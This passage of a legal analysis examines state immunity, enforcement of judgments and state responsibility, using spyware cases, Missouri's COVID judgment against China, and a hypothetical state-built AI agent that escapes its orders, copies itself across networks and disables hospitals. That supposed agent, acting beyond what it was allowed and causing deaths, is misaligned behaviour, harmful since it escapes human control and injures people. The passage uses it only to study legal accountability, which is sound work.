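Lord Leggatt thought that people act where they are, so if someone on the Scottish bank of the River Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, the shooting happens in Scotland and the injury in England. He doubted that judges could find any other workable line between an act and its effects. As a warning, he cited an 1893 American ruling that a man who fires into another state is legally present wherever his bullet goes.

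His main objection was about international law. A principal purpose of the 1978 Act was to let Britain join the European Convention. The Convention allows members to create wider exceptions to immunity, but not ones that reduce states' immunity for sovereign acts. He therefore thought the majority had interpreted the Act in a way that breached the treaty Parliament passed it to comply with. He also found no case anywhere in which a court had denied immunity for the sovereign act of an agent who was abroad, and the majority acknowledged that nobody had shown them one.

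Lord Burrows, who also dissented, thought section 5 was at least ambiguous, so judges had to choose the meaning that fitted the treaty. The drafters of 1978 knew nothing of drones or the internet and may not have thought a presence requirement worth writing down. He gave the example of a woman who lives in France. A foreign state hacks her laptop while she changes planes in Britain, and she becomes ill after discovering the hack at home. On the claimants' reading, she could sue in London, although very little of this happened in Britain.

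The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument on international law. The majority declined to say whether customary international law contains a tort exception for sovereign acts. It held only that Britain had a reasonable basis in 1978 to think it could enact one, and much of its evidence dates from after that year. The majority's rule suits modern technology far better, though Lord Leggatt would have left that improvement to a new treaty.

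The decision nevertheless binds lower British courts. EAPIL's *Private International Law Bonanza in the UK Supreme Court* (2026), a specialist blog post, considers it particularly important because it covers automated cyber operations. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026), a law firm's client note, says it may lead to claims over attacks on critical infrastructure. Singapore and Australia modelled their statutes on the British one, so their courts may have to choose between the same two readings.

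### The Al-Masarir award

Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist on YouTube, had already won damages in London as a victim of spyware. He sued Saudi Arabia for hacking two of his phones in 2018 with Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and for an assault in London that August. The High Court rejected Saudi Arabia's plea of immunity in 2022, after finding that it was probably behind both the hacking and the assault.

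Saudi Arabia appealed but did not provide the security for costs that the Court of Appeal had ordered, so its appeal failed. It then stopped taking part in the case. Mr Justice Saini (2026), in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, gave judgment for Al-Masarir in January 2026 without a trial. LBC reported an award of £3,025,662.83, including £100,500 for pain and suffering and more than £2.5 million for lost future earnings. By then, Saudi Arabia had ignored two orders to pay a total of £330,000 towards his legal costs.

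It was the first successful judgment of its kind in Britain, according to Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026) in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*. They list similar claims against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, but caution that nobody has tested such a claim against a state that seriously defends itself. They expect future trials to depend on who operated the spyware and whether it caused the injury. *Shehabi* took six years to get past immunity, and the claimants still have to prove their case.

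### The American rule

American judges have reached the opposite result on almost identical facts. A man suing under the name Kidane had left Ethiopia, received asylum in the United States, become a citizen and settled in Maryland. He opened an email attachment, allegedly from the Ethiopian government, that put FinSpy on his computer. In *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, Judge Henderson (2017) held for a federal appeals court in Washington that Ethiopia was immune. The exception applies only if the "entire tort", meaning both the injury and the act that caused it, occurs in the United States. The infected computer was in Maryland, but the programming and the intention to spy were abroad.

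Kidane relied on two older cases in which foreign states had lost their immunity. In one, Chilean agents killed a former ambassador with a car bomb in Washington. In the other, gunmen killed a man in California, allegedly at a Taiwanese admiral's direction. Henderson distinguished both because the killers' conduct on American soil was a tort regardless of anything done abroad.

*Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception* (Hayward 2017), a law student's critique, calls the decision a dramatic and unexplained departure from precedent. The statute's wording does not obviously require the entire tort rule, because it refers to injury or damage "occurring in the United States" and does not expressly say that the wrongful act must occur there too. But American courts had applied the rule since the 1980s, and in 2019 a judge used it to dismiss the Democratic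 National Committee's claim against Russia for hacking its computers.

In 2016, Congress relaxed the rule to let victims of international terrorism in the United States sue a foreign state wherever it acted, unless the state was merely negligent. A bill to create a similar exception for cyberattacks, introduced in 2019 and again in 2021, did not pass. The US government runs many cyber operations of its own, so it has reason to be cautious about such a precedent.

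### Version 1 in London and Washington

If State B were the United Kingdom, the families of patients who died would have a good argument that State A is not immune, since the *Shehabi* majority used hospital computers as an example. State A could reply that the agent chose its own route. People in Bahrain operated FinSpy, whereas nobody in State A told the agent to enter a hospital. The majority required the act in Britain to be attributable to the foreign state, and they were not considering software that picks its own targets. Still, their remarks about non-human agency support the families' case, and a state that releases software able to spread can hardly deny responsibility for its spread.

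If State A's armed forces ran the agent from a base at home, section 5 of the 1978 Act would remove the state's immunity. Oddly, the state would keep its common-law immunity for sovereign acts if its soldiers sabotaged a hospital in person, because the Act does not apply to what foreign forces do while present in Britain. Lord Burrows took this difference as a sign that Parliament never meant section 5 to reach people abroad. In an armed conflict, the 2012 ruling would require Britain to grant immunity under international law, but British judges would still have to follow a clear statute.

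If State B were instead the United States, the families would almost certainly lose, because State A's officials built and launched the agent abroad. The families might argue that each new copy on an American machine was a separate tort in the United States. A former prisoner made a similar argument in *Jerez v. Republic of Cuba* (2014), after Cuban officials had allegedly injected him with hepatitis C. He argued that a separate tort occurred each time the virus replicated in his body after he reached the United States. The court held that the replication was only a continuing injury from an act in Cuba.

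The *Jerez* court suggested that a bomb or a package of anthrax sent from abroad would be different, since it would do all its harm inside the country. An escaped agent arguably resembles the package more than the virus. But Henderson treated that remark as non-binding and declined to extend it to spyware. A plaintiff who won on this point might still lose, because the American exception excludes claims over discretionary decisions, much like the rule that protects the US government at home.

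### Losses that stay outside

Defeating immunity for the deaths in version 1 would not let the court hear claims for the whole $100 billion. Section 5 covers injury and damage to tangible property, and much of the cost of a long power cut is neither.

| Loss in Britain | Is State A immune under section 5? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies when hospital systems fail | No |
| A surge burns out transformers | No |
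| An injured patient can never work again | No, because the lost earnings follow from the injury |
| A factory stands idle for two weeks, undamaged | Yes, because the loss is purely economic |
| Thieves copy medical records, and nobody falls ill | Yes |
| A patient develops a psychiatric illness on learning of the theft | Probably not |
| The agent wipes files but leaves the hardware working | Unclear |

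Lord Leggatt used this pattern against the majority. He saw no principle that would let one person sue over psychiatric injury from a hack while the state stayed immune for a hack that caused massive financial damage. His objection is fair, but it applies as much to the wording of section 5 as to the majority's reading. If a foreign state's soldiers broke into a London bank and emptied its accounts without damaging anything, section 5 would not cover the financial loss either.

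Claimants therefore have a strong reason to plead an injury. Al-Masarir's award consisted mostly of lost income, which he could recover because depression had ended his career. The factory owner's loss, however large, did not result from such an injury.

### If a state-owned company sold the model

Now suppose a company owned by State A sells the agent as a commercial product to a power company in State B. The agent malfunctions and cuts off power to the hospitals. Immunity is a much smaller obstacle here because the sale is ordinary trade.

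In Britain, a company separate from the government has immunity only for acts it performs with sovereign authority, and only where the state itself would have been immune. Selling software is not an exercise of sovereign authority. If State A signed the contract itself, it would fall under the exception for commercial transactions, which covers any contract to supply goods or services. That exception applies even if no act took place in Britain, and it is not limited to physical harm, so the power company could also claim its financial losses.

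In the United States, a company counts as part of a foreign state if the state directly owns most of its shares. Such a company is immune by default, but the commercial activity exception allows suits over acts abroad that are connected with commercial activity and have a direct effect in the United States. The entire tort rule does not apply to this exception. In 1993, an American court used the exception to let a crash victim sue Renault, which the French state then owned. Missouri used it against China over hoarded medical supplies.

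A state does not lose immunity merely because a commercial sale preceded the harm. In *OBB Personenverkehr AG v. Sachs* (2015), a woman had bought a rail pass in Massachusetts and lost her legs under a train of the Austrian state railway in Innsbruck. The US Supreme Court upheld immunity because her claim was about the accident in Austria, not the sale. Likewise, if the company sold the agent to State A's spies and they attacked the hospitals, a claim about the attack would concern a sovereign act, even though the purchase was commercial.

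The outcome is less clear if a government laboratory publishes a powerful model for anyone to download free. Private companies release models too, so the act does not look distinctly sovereign. But giving a model away is not obviously trade, which an American court would look for.

### When the defendant is a private firm

In version 2, the victims could sue State A's contractor instead of State A. WhatsApp brought a similar suit against NSO Group in California in 2019, after NSO's Pegasus spyware had reached about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp's servers. NSO tried to block the suit by arguing that it sold only to governments and acted as their agent, so it should share their immunity.

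A federal appeals court disagreed in 2021. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act determines which entities have immunity, and NSO was neither a state body nor a company owned by a foreign state. The identity of its customers made no difference, and the court refused to apply older common-law immunity. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023.

The trial judge found NSO liable in December 2024 for breaking anti-hacking laws and its contract with WhatsApp. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive award to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

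A contractor in version 2 would therefore not have foreign state immunity in an American court, even if State A did. The defences available to US government contractors may not help it either, because those defences protect American policy.

Other countries may grant the contractor immunity more readily. Under the UN Convention, an entity counts as the state to the extent that it has the right to exercise sovereign authority and is actually doing so. China's law also covers organisations and individuals that a foreign state has authorised to exercise such authority. A company that only sells software to State A would probably not qualify, but one that runs offensive cyber operations under a formal delegation of power might be immune in Beijing for conduct that would expose it to trial in San Francisco.

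## Collecting from a foreign state: immunity from execution

If State A loses in State B's courts and refuses to pay, the families can try to seize State A's property, but immunity from execution is harder to overcome than immunity from jurisdiction.

In 1997 a Greek court ordered Germany to pay damages to relatives of the more than 200 people murdered by German soldiers in the Greek village of Distomo in June 1944. Germany did not pay, and the Greek justice minister withheld the consent that Greek law required before anyone could seize German state property in Greece. The relatives took their judgment to Italy and obtained a charge over Villa Vigoni, a German-owned cultural centre near Lake Como. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that the charge violated Germany's immunity, because Germany used the villa for a public purpose and had not agreed to the charge.

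### What a court can seize

Before 1976, American courts would not let claimants seize a foreign state's property. Sections 1610 and 1611 of the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act now allow some seizures. The 2004 UN Convention protects similar kinds of property but makes other property easier for claimants to seize.

| Property | US Act | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Embassies and the bank accounts that run them | Immune, mainly under diplomatic law | Immune |
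| Military property | Immune | Immune |
| Central bank reserves | Immune if the bank holds them for its own account, unless the state explicitly waives this | Immune unless the state consents or sets them aside for the claim |
| Other property in commercial use | Open to seizure in listed cases, such as a waiver, an arbitration award, or use of the property in the activity behind the claim | Open to seizure if it has a connection with the body that the claimant sued |
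| Other property in public use | Immune | Immune unless the state consents or sets it aside for the claim |

Central bank reserves matter most for a very large claim, because few states have other assets abroad large enough to pay it. A legislature can remove their immunity. In 2012 the US Congress let victims of terrorism collect about $1.75 billion in bonds belonging to Iran's central bank, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016). Governments are usually wary of setting such precedents, as in the long argument over using immobilised Russian reserves for Ukraine.

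US law lets a victim sue a foreign state under the tort exception, but section 1610 offers almost no way to collect from the state afterwards. Unless the state has waived immunity, the victim's main option is to collect from a liability insurance policy that covers the claim. Relatives of the former Chilean ambassador and the colleague killed by the car bomb in Washington won a judgment of about $5 million against Chile. In 1984 an appeals court stopped them from seizing the assets of Chile's state airline, partly because a political murder is not a commercial activity. Chile eventually made an ex gratia payment of about $2.6 million under an agreement with the US government.

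### Why a state-owned company's assets are not the state's

The airline was also a separate company. The US Supreme Court had recently explained why that matters in *First National City Bank v. Banco Para el Comercio Exterior de Cuba* (*Bancec*, 1983). A Cuban state bank had sued an American bank over a sugar deal. Cuba had meanwhile seized the American bank's Cuban branches, and the American bank wanted to subtract that loss from what it owed.

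The Court held that judges should presume that a government's companies are separate from it, so that creditors of one cannot take the property of the other. The presumption does not hold if the state controls the company so extensively that the company is just its agent, or if treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. The American bank won because Cuba had dissolved its own bank and would have collected the money itself, without being held liable for the branches it had seized.

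Without this presumption, few people would lend to a state-owned company, since any creditor of the government could take the company's assets. But the presumption also lets State A limit its exposure by putting a dangerous AI programme into a company that has little more than rented servers. Under section 1610, victims who won a tort judgment against that company could take any property it had in the United States if it did business there, but they could not normally take State A's property.

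### Missouri's claims against China

Missouri's lawsuit over COVID-19 has run into nearly all of these rules. In April 2020 the state sued nine defendants, including the Chinese government, the Communist Party, Hubei province, the city of Wuhan and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It alleged public nuisance, abnormally dangerous activity, failure to stop the virus from spreading, and hoarding of protective equipment such as masks.

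Missouri's claim against China for abnormally dangerous activity concerned coronavirus research, according to *Further Thoughts About Missouri's COVID Suit Against China*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog. Such claims do not depend on fault, so this one is probably the closest precedent for a suit over dangerous AI research. No court decided whether the research was abnormally dangerous. In *Missouri v. People's Republic of China*, a federal appeals court held that China was immune from every claim except the one about hoarding (Stras, 2024).

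The tort exception did not help Missouri because it excludes discretionary decisions. Everything in the complaint, from allowing large gatherings in Wuhan to taking legal action against doctors who shared information, was a policy choice. That left the commercial activity exception. Even if the research was commercial, Stras thought its effects in the United States were too indirect. An infected person had to leave China, the virus had to reach Missouri, officials had to order people to stay at home, and people had to comply, all before the state's economy suffered.

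The hoarding claim survived because a private company can also try to corner a market. Missouri alleged that China bought up masks around the world and took over factories that made them for American companies, while other countries knew little about the virus. The shortage followed directly because nobody else had time to respond.

Missouri could therefore sue over the supply of masks but not over the deaths of more than 20,000 residents. Claims over government AI research might be divided in the same way. Foreign buyers might be able to sue State A for secretly buying up most of the world's advanced chips, but a suit over deaths caused by an agent that its security agency's research produced would probably be barred. An agent that copies itself across networks doesn't need infected travellers to spread it, as a virus does, so its effects might count as direct, but the agency's research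 would still not be commercial.

### How $8 billion became $24 billion

None of the defendants appeared in court. An American judge can give judgment against an absent foreign state only on "evidence satisfactory to the court", but some judges accept a claimant's undisputed evidence as true. Judge Limbaugh of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri did so in *Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2025). By then Missouri had turned its hoarding claim into an antitrust claim, and antitrust law entitles a successful claimant to three times its losses.

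| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost tax revenue, 2020 to 2051 | $8,040,000,000 |
| Extra spending on protective equipment in 2020 | $122,941,819 |
| Total losses | $8,162,941,819 |
| Total after trebling | $24,488,825,457 |

Interest at 3.91% adds more than $950 million a year. The extra spending makes up only 1.5% of the losses. The rest is one economist's estimate of how the hoarding affected tax revenue over three decades.

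Dodge (2025), in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit*, calls the damages calculations "fanciful". The judgment does not separate the effects of hoarding from those of other causes, such as Missouri's delay in telling people to stay home. Trebling the damages may also have been unlawful for most of the defendants, because the Act exempts foreign states, though not their legally separate agencies, from punitive damages. Without trebling, the award would be $8.16 billion.

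### Property used for the hoarding

In November 2025 Missouri said it would collect what it could, "starting with Chinese-owned assets, including farmland", according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Hanaway Advances Toward Securing Missouri’s Historic $24 Billion Judgment*. But the judgment binds only the nine defendants. Dodge gives the example of Smithfield Foods, a large pork producer in Missouri owned by a private Chinese conglomerate. Missouri cannot take Smithfield's property, because the company was not a defendant.

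Property that the Chinese government itself owns is not much easier to take. Under section 1610(a)(2), the government must have used it for commercial activity in the United States, and specifically for the activity on which the claim is based. A ministry's bank account in New York might qualify if the ministry had paid American mask suppliers from it, but US Treasury bonds that China holds as an investment would not. In *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025), Dodge wrote that he could not imagine any asset that would meet the test.

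The rule makes some sense for ordinary trade. A state that opens a shipping office in New York risks the office's property but not everything else it owns in the country. If it fails to pay a supplier, the supplier may well find an account or equipment that the office used for the contract. But hoarding consisted largely of taking goods out of the United States, so it left little there to seize.

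The test is easier to meet for the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences because they are legally separate from the government. If either does business in the United States, Missouri could take any of its property there. But Missouri is pursuing only the six defendants whose property is hardest to reach. It asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to them, but not to the institute, the academy or the Communist Party. Missouri had originally notified those three of the lawsuit by email, which Dodge thinks was invalid.

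Mississippi has the same problem with a judgment it won on 14 November 2025 for more than $25 billion. Its actual damages were about $4 billion. Nearly all the rest came from a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20.8 million masks, gloves and other items. A different state law set a penalty of $500 for each death that Mississippi blamed on the hoarding. Dodge points out that the ban on punitive damages against foreign states seems to rule out such penalties for four of the five defendants. Mississippi told the judge that China owned $768.6 billion in Treasury bonds, but to collect from them it would have to show that China used them to hoard masks.

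### The countersuit and the latest position

In April 2025 Wuhan's city government, the virology institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sued Missouri and two of its former attorneys general for defamation. A Wuhan court accepted the case in a notice published on 3 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). The plaintiffs reportedly want 356.44 billion yuan, or about $53 billion.

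They too would struggle to collect. *China’s Covid Countersuit*, another post by Dodge, explains that Chinese courts can seize a foreign state's property if it is in China, in commercial use and connected to the litigation. Missouri probably has no such property. But if Missouri persuaded an American court to seize China's Treasury bonds, China could respond by withdrawing immunity from US government property on its territory. The federal government therefore has good reason to hope that Missouri fails. *China’s lawsuit makes Missouri’s $25 billion COVID judgment even harder to collect* (Hancock, 2025) reports that experts in international law thought the countersuit made Missouri's already remote chance of collecting even smaller.

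On 31 August 2026, Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. They argue that the court had no jurisdiction over them and that the judgment interferes in foreign affairs.

Missouri replies that Hubei and the academy are too late, since they waited almost 18 months. A US Supreme Court decision from January 2026 may help Missouri. It requires even a party that calls a judgment void to challenge it within a reasonable time, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026). No ruling on the challenge had been reported by early December.

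### When states do pay

Governments routinely pay foreign lenders and suppliers, usually without a lawsuit. When they do not, the creditor often has an arbitration award or a waiver of immunity, which is standard in international bonds. Under section 1610, either one allows execution against any property that the state uses for commercial activity in the United States. The creditor does not have to show that the property is connected to the debt, whereas the requirement to show such a connection will probably defeat Missouri.

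Even then, seizing property is hard. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, most bondholders accepted heavy losses, but a few hedge funds refused. In 2012 one of them, NML Capital, persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. The funds did better with a New York judge's order that barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the funds. In 2016 a new Argentine government, which wanted to resume borrowing abroad, agreed to pay the four main funds about $4.65 billion.

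The mining company Crystallex won an arbitration award of about $1.2 billion against Venezuela in 2016 over a gold mine. American judges found that Venezuela controlled its national oil company so extensively that the *Bancec* presumption did not apply. Crystallex could therefore pursue the oil company's shares in the parent of Citgo, a large American refiner. In November 2025 a judge approved a sale of the shares for about $5.9 billion to pay creditors. Russia, by contrast, has refused to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who won more than $50 billion in 2014.

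These creditors mostly had advantages that the victims of a runaway AI agent would lack. A bondholder can refuse to lend unless the state waives its immunity, but a hospital patient in State B has never dealt with State A and so had no chance to ask for a waiver. A state that fails to pay bondholders will find it harder to borrow, while one that ignores a judgment over a cyber operation may still borrow as cheaply as before. An arbitration award is enforceable in more than 170 countries under a 1958 treaty, but no treaty of similar reach covers court judgments over a state's sovereign acts.

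States do sometimes pay for such acts, as Chile did, but usually because the victims' own government pressed them.

### A judgment for State B's victims

Suppose State B is Britain and the families win in version 1, where State A's own agency ran the agent. The State Immunity Act 1978 lets a British court seize property that a foreign state uses or intends to use for commercial purposes, even if the property has no connection with the claim. An American court could do much less, even if the families somehow got past the entire tort rule and won there.

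| State A's property | After a British judgment | After an American judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy, warship or central bank reserves | Immune | Immune |
| Office block let to private businesses | Probably open to seizure | Immune, because the claim is not commercial |
| Insurance payout covering the agent's harm | Unclear | Open to seizure |
| Aircraft belonging to a separate state airline | Not available for State A's debts | Not available for State A's debts |

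A state is unlikely to have insured its cyber operations, so an American judgment would probably be worth nothing. A small claim might be collectable in Britain. One London office block could easily cover the £3 million that Al-Masarir won from Saudi Arabia, if Saudi Arabia owns one and lets it commercially. To collect for 2,000 deaths and a damaged power grid, the families would need much more property than most states use commercially in Britain.

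A sovereign wealth fund might be large enough to pay the claim, but State A can protect it from creditors. In 2005 an English judge held that the assets of Kazakhstan's national fund were immune because they belonged to its central bank, so an American investor could not use them to collect an arbitration award. Holding investments through a separate company also helps protect them. In 2012 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some other jurisdictions, refused to let a creditor of the Democratic Republic of the Congo take the assets of the country's state mining company.

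State A would also have time to sell its property before the claimants could collect. The claimants in *Shehabi* took six years just to overcome immunity from jurisdiction, while State A could sell an office block in a few months. A British court cannot order a foreign state to keep its property in the country during the case unless the state has agreed in writing.

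## When AI harm is a breach of international law by the state

State B's government can also bring its own claim against State A under international law. Immunity does not bar this claim, because no national court has to judge a foreign state. But State B must prove attribution and breach, the two elements of an internationally wrongful act under the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility.

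Attribution here is a legal test, separate from the detective work of finding out who launched an attack, which cybersecurity specialists also call attribution. In 2018 the United States, Britain and other countries blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) puts the damage at about $10 billion in 65 countries and notes that nobody has held a state accountable for it. Russia denies involvement. If the accusation is right, legal attribution is easy, because the military is part of the state.

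### Attribution in the three versions

Version 1 is just as easy. Article 4 covers every state organ, from a ministry to a single soldier, and Article 7 extends this to organs that disobey their instructions. State A could not escape responsibility by showing that an engineer had connected the agent to the internet against orders.

In version 2, State B would first look to Article 5, which covers companies with governmental powers, such as a security firm that guards prisons. If a State A statute let licensed companies conduct cyber operations on the state's behalf, the company would probably qualify. Most government contractors would not, because a contract to supply a service does not normally confer public powers.

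Otherwise State B would have to rely on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who committed atrocities in Nicaragua. The Court held that even selecting the contras' targets and planning their operation as a whole would not have made those atrocities American conduct. The United States would have to have had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed them. It was still responsible for its own acts, such as mining Nicaraguan harbours.

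The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), under which overall control of an organised armed group is enough. A state can have such control by helping to plan and coordinate the group's military actions. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, favours this test for armed groups that use AI, because opaque algorithms and weaker human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

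However, the International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). Bosnia wanted Serbia held responsible for the murder of more than 7,000 men at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces, which Serbia had supported with money and supplies. The Court thought the looser test stretched state responsibility too far. Bosnia had to prove that Serbia had given instructions for, or controlled, the operation in which the killings took place, and it had not done so.

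Whether harm by an AI agent is attributable to a state depends largely on what counts as an operation. If the operation is the launch of the agent, and State A ordered the launch, the harm that followed is arguably State A's conduct. If each intrusion into a hospital is a separate operation, neither State A nor the company controlled any of them. The first view makes more sense for software that works without step-by-step approval, because on the second view nobody would have conducted the operations.

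A further difficulty arises if the agent went beyond its orders, because Article 7 does not extend to companies that fall only under Article 8. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives a private party lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. It matters whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it.

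| Arrangement in version 2 | Relevant rule | Is the harm State A's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| A statute empowers the company to conduct cyber operations for the state | Article 5 | Yes, even if the agent exceeded its limits |
| Officials order the company to attack a named network with an agent that they know copies itself | Article 8, instructions | Probably, because the spread is incidental to the task |
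| Officials supervise the attack as it happens and can stop it | Article 8, control | Probably |
| A ministry pays for the agent and suggests targets, but the company decides when and how to attack | Article 8, control | Probably not, after *Nicaragua* |
| The company tries out the agent on its own initiative between government jobs | None | No |

In a claim between states, State B needs to prove close direction by the government, even though such direction hurts the victims' case under American contractor law.

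In version 3 the company acts entirely for itself, so its conduct can be attributed to State A only under Article 11, which covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's conduct, but that the continuing occupation became Iran's conduct once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. Article 11 would probably not apply if State A's leaders merely welcomed the power cut in State B, but it probably would if they took over the agent's access to State B's networks and kept the power off.

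Without anything like this, the dispute would be about whether State A had a duty to regulate or stop the company.

### Does it matter that a machine made the choice?

Nobody in version 1 decided to disable a hospital. This is a problem if, as Boutin thinks in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, attribution always depends on human conduct. She still concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states, because the relevant human is not always the one operating the system.

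If a soldier uses image recognition as an aid but can also see the target, the relevant decision is the soldier's. The operator of an air defence system in automatic mode may have only moments to intervene and little idea of what is happening, so Boutin relies instead on the decision to deploy the system and the limits that commanders set for it. She would often do the same when an operator approves software's target recommendations without any real ability to check them. In version 1, State B would point to the officials' decision to launch an agent that could spread.

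Others see no need to look for a human decision. Nayak and colleagues argue that Article 4 makes an organ's conduct the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also finds that existing military AI raises no unique problem of state responsibility. The two approaches would rarely lead to different results, since somebody must at least have decided to run the system.

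Pacholska notes that a few scholars disagree. They think a state cannot be responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless it directly and effectively controls the machine's actions. Boutin accepts that the link to human conduct could become too weak if future systems developed beyond human control. One could then treat the system as the state's agent under Article 8, but she dislikes this because it suggests that software can be a legal person. The approach would also leave open what happens when the system exceeds its instructions, given the limits of Article 7. Pacholska would avoid that difficulty by treating such systems much like state organs.

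The doubts seem weak for version 1. If autonomy broke the link, a state could reduce its responsibility by supervising its systems less, and a tribunal seems unlikely to accept that. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what was foreseeable. His example is Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly designed for particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. In his view, a state that deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing or supervision should answer for such predictable effects.

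Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would make a state responsible for an autonomous cyber system's actions even if no human chose the target. But they would excuse the state if it scored well enough on their measure of human control and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This exception could leave State B worse off than it is now, because Article 7 gives State A no such excuse for its own agency's actions.

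### Finding an obligation that State A broke

Even if everything the agent did counts as State A's conduct, State B still has to identify an international obligation that State A breached, because no general rule makes states pay for all the harm their AI systems cause.

| Obligation | What it demands | Main difficulty in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | No operations with effects like those of a military attack | The harm was accidental |
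| Respect for sovereignty | No harmful interference in another state's territory | Governments disagree about how it applies to cyber operations |
| Laws of war | Protection of civilians and hospitals, and precautions before attacks | They require an armed conflict |
| Human rights | Respect for life, and protection of it | The victims were outside State A's territory |
| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | Reasonable measures to prevent significant harm | It developed for physical and environmental harm |

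On scale alone, 2,000 deaths would meet any test for the use of force. Marques reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences. He wants intention to matter less, partly because when an AI system chose the harmful step, intention is hard to establish. But governments do not usually treat accidents as attacks. When India mistakenly fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan protested the violation of its airspace and demanded a joint investigation.

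Sovereignty is probably the better basis for State B's claim, because an accidental intrusion can violate it. France thinks that merely penetrating its computer systems can be a violation. Britain has said since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations. On the British view, State B would need to show something more, such as an attempt to coerce its government, and a runaway agent is not trying to coerce anyone.

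The laws of war are more detailed, but they would apply only if the operation took place in an armed conflict. Even then, State A might deny that disabling a hospital's computers was an "attack". Nayak and colleagues note that the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts, who studied how international law applies to cyber operations, could not agree whether an operation counts as an attack if it stops a system from working without physically damaging it.

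Pacholska sees the real gap in how these laws deal with mistakes. In her example, villagers fleeing at night carry machetes for protection and approach a military base. An AI defence system identifies them as a threat, sentries wrongly confirm it, and the commander opens fire. Scholars disagree about whether the attack was unlawful if the commander took every feasible precaution. She finds that past decisions, including a 2005 award by the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, modestly support the view that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation.

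Claimants therefore do better to focus on precautions. An army that relied on old data or skipped a check may have broken the law even if it sincerely believed it was attacking soldiers. This would probably be Iran's best argument about the school in Minab. Boutin adds that a breach can occur before anyone is hurt. A 1977 treaty, which the United States never joined, requires its members to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it, and she argues that they must also test AI systems they buy from companies. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon in this way.

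A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law, if it knows the circumstances. Boutin gives the example of a government that supplies an ally with AI-generated lists of possible targets and learns that the ally keeps attacking the wrong people. Zigane argues that US military aid to Israel already seems to meet the conditions. State B might likewise have a claim against a country that gave State A the agent knowing how State A planned to use it.

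### The duty to prevent harm across borders

None of these obligations deals directly with version 3, where a private company caused the harm. State B would rely mainly on the duty to prevent cross-border harm, which began with a dispute about air pollution.

A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington with sulphur dioxide. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, provided that clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to pay $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, and the tribunal set rules for how the smelter could operate. Although a government paid for what a company did, the case is a limited precedent for version 3. The two countries' agreement to arbitrate already assumed that Canada would pay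 for proven damage, so the tribunal never had to decide whether Canada had taken reasonable care.

In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The Court inferred from circumstantial evidence that Albania must have known about them, partly because it kept a close watch on the channel. Even if Albania learned of the mines only shortly before the explosions, it had about two hours to warn the ships. The Court based Albania's responsibility on several principles, including every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

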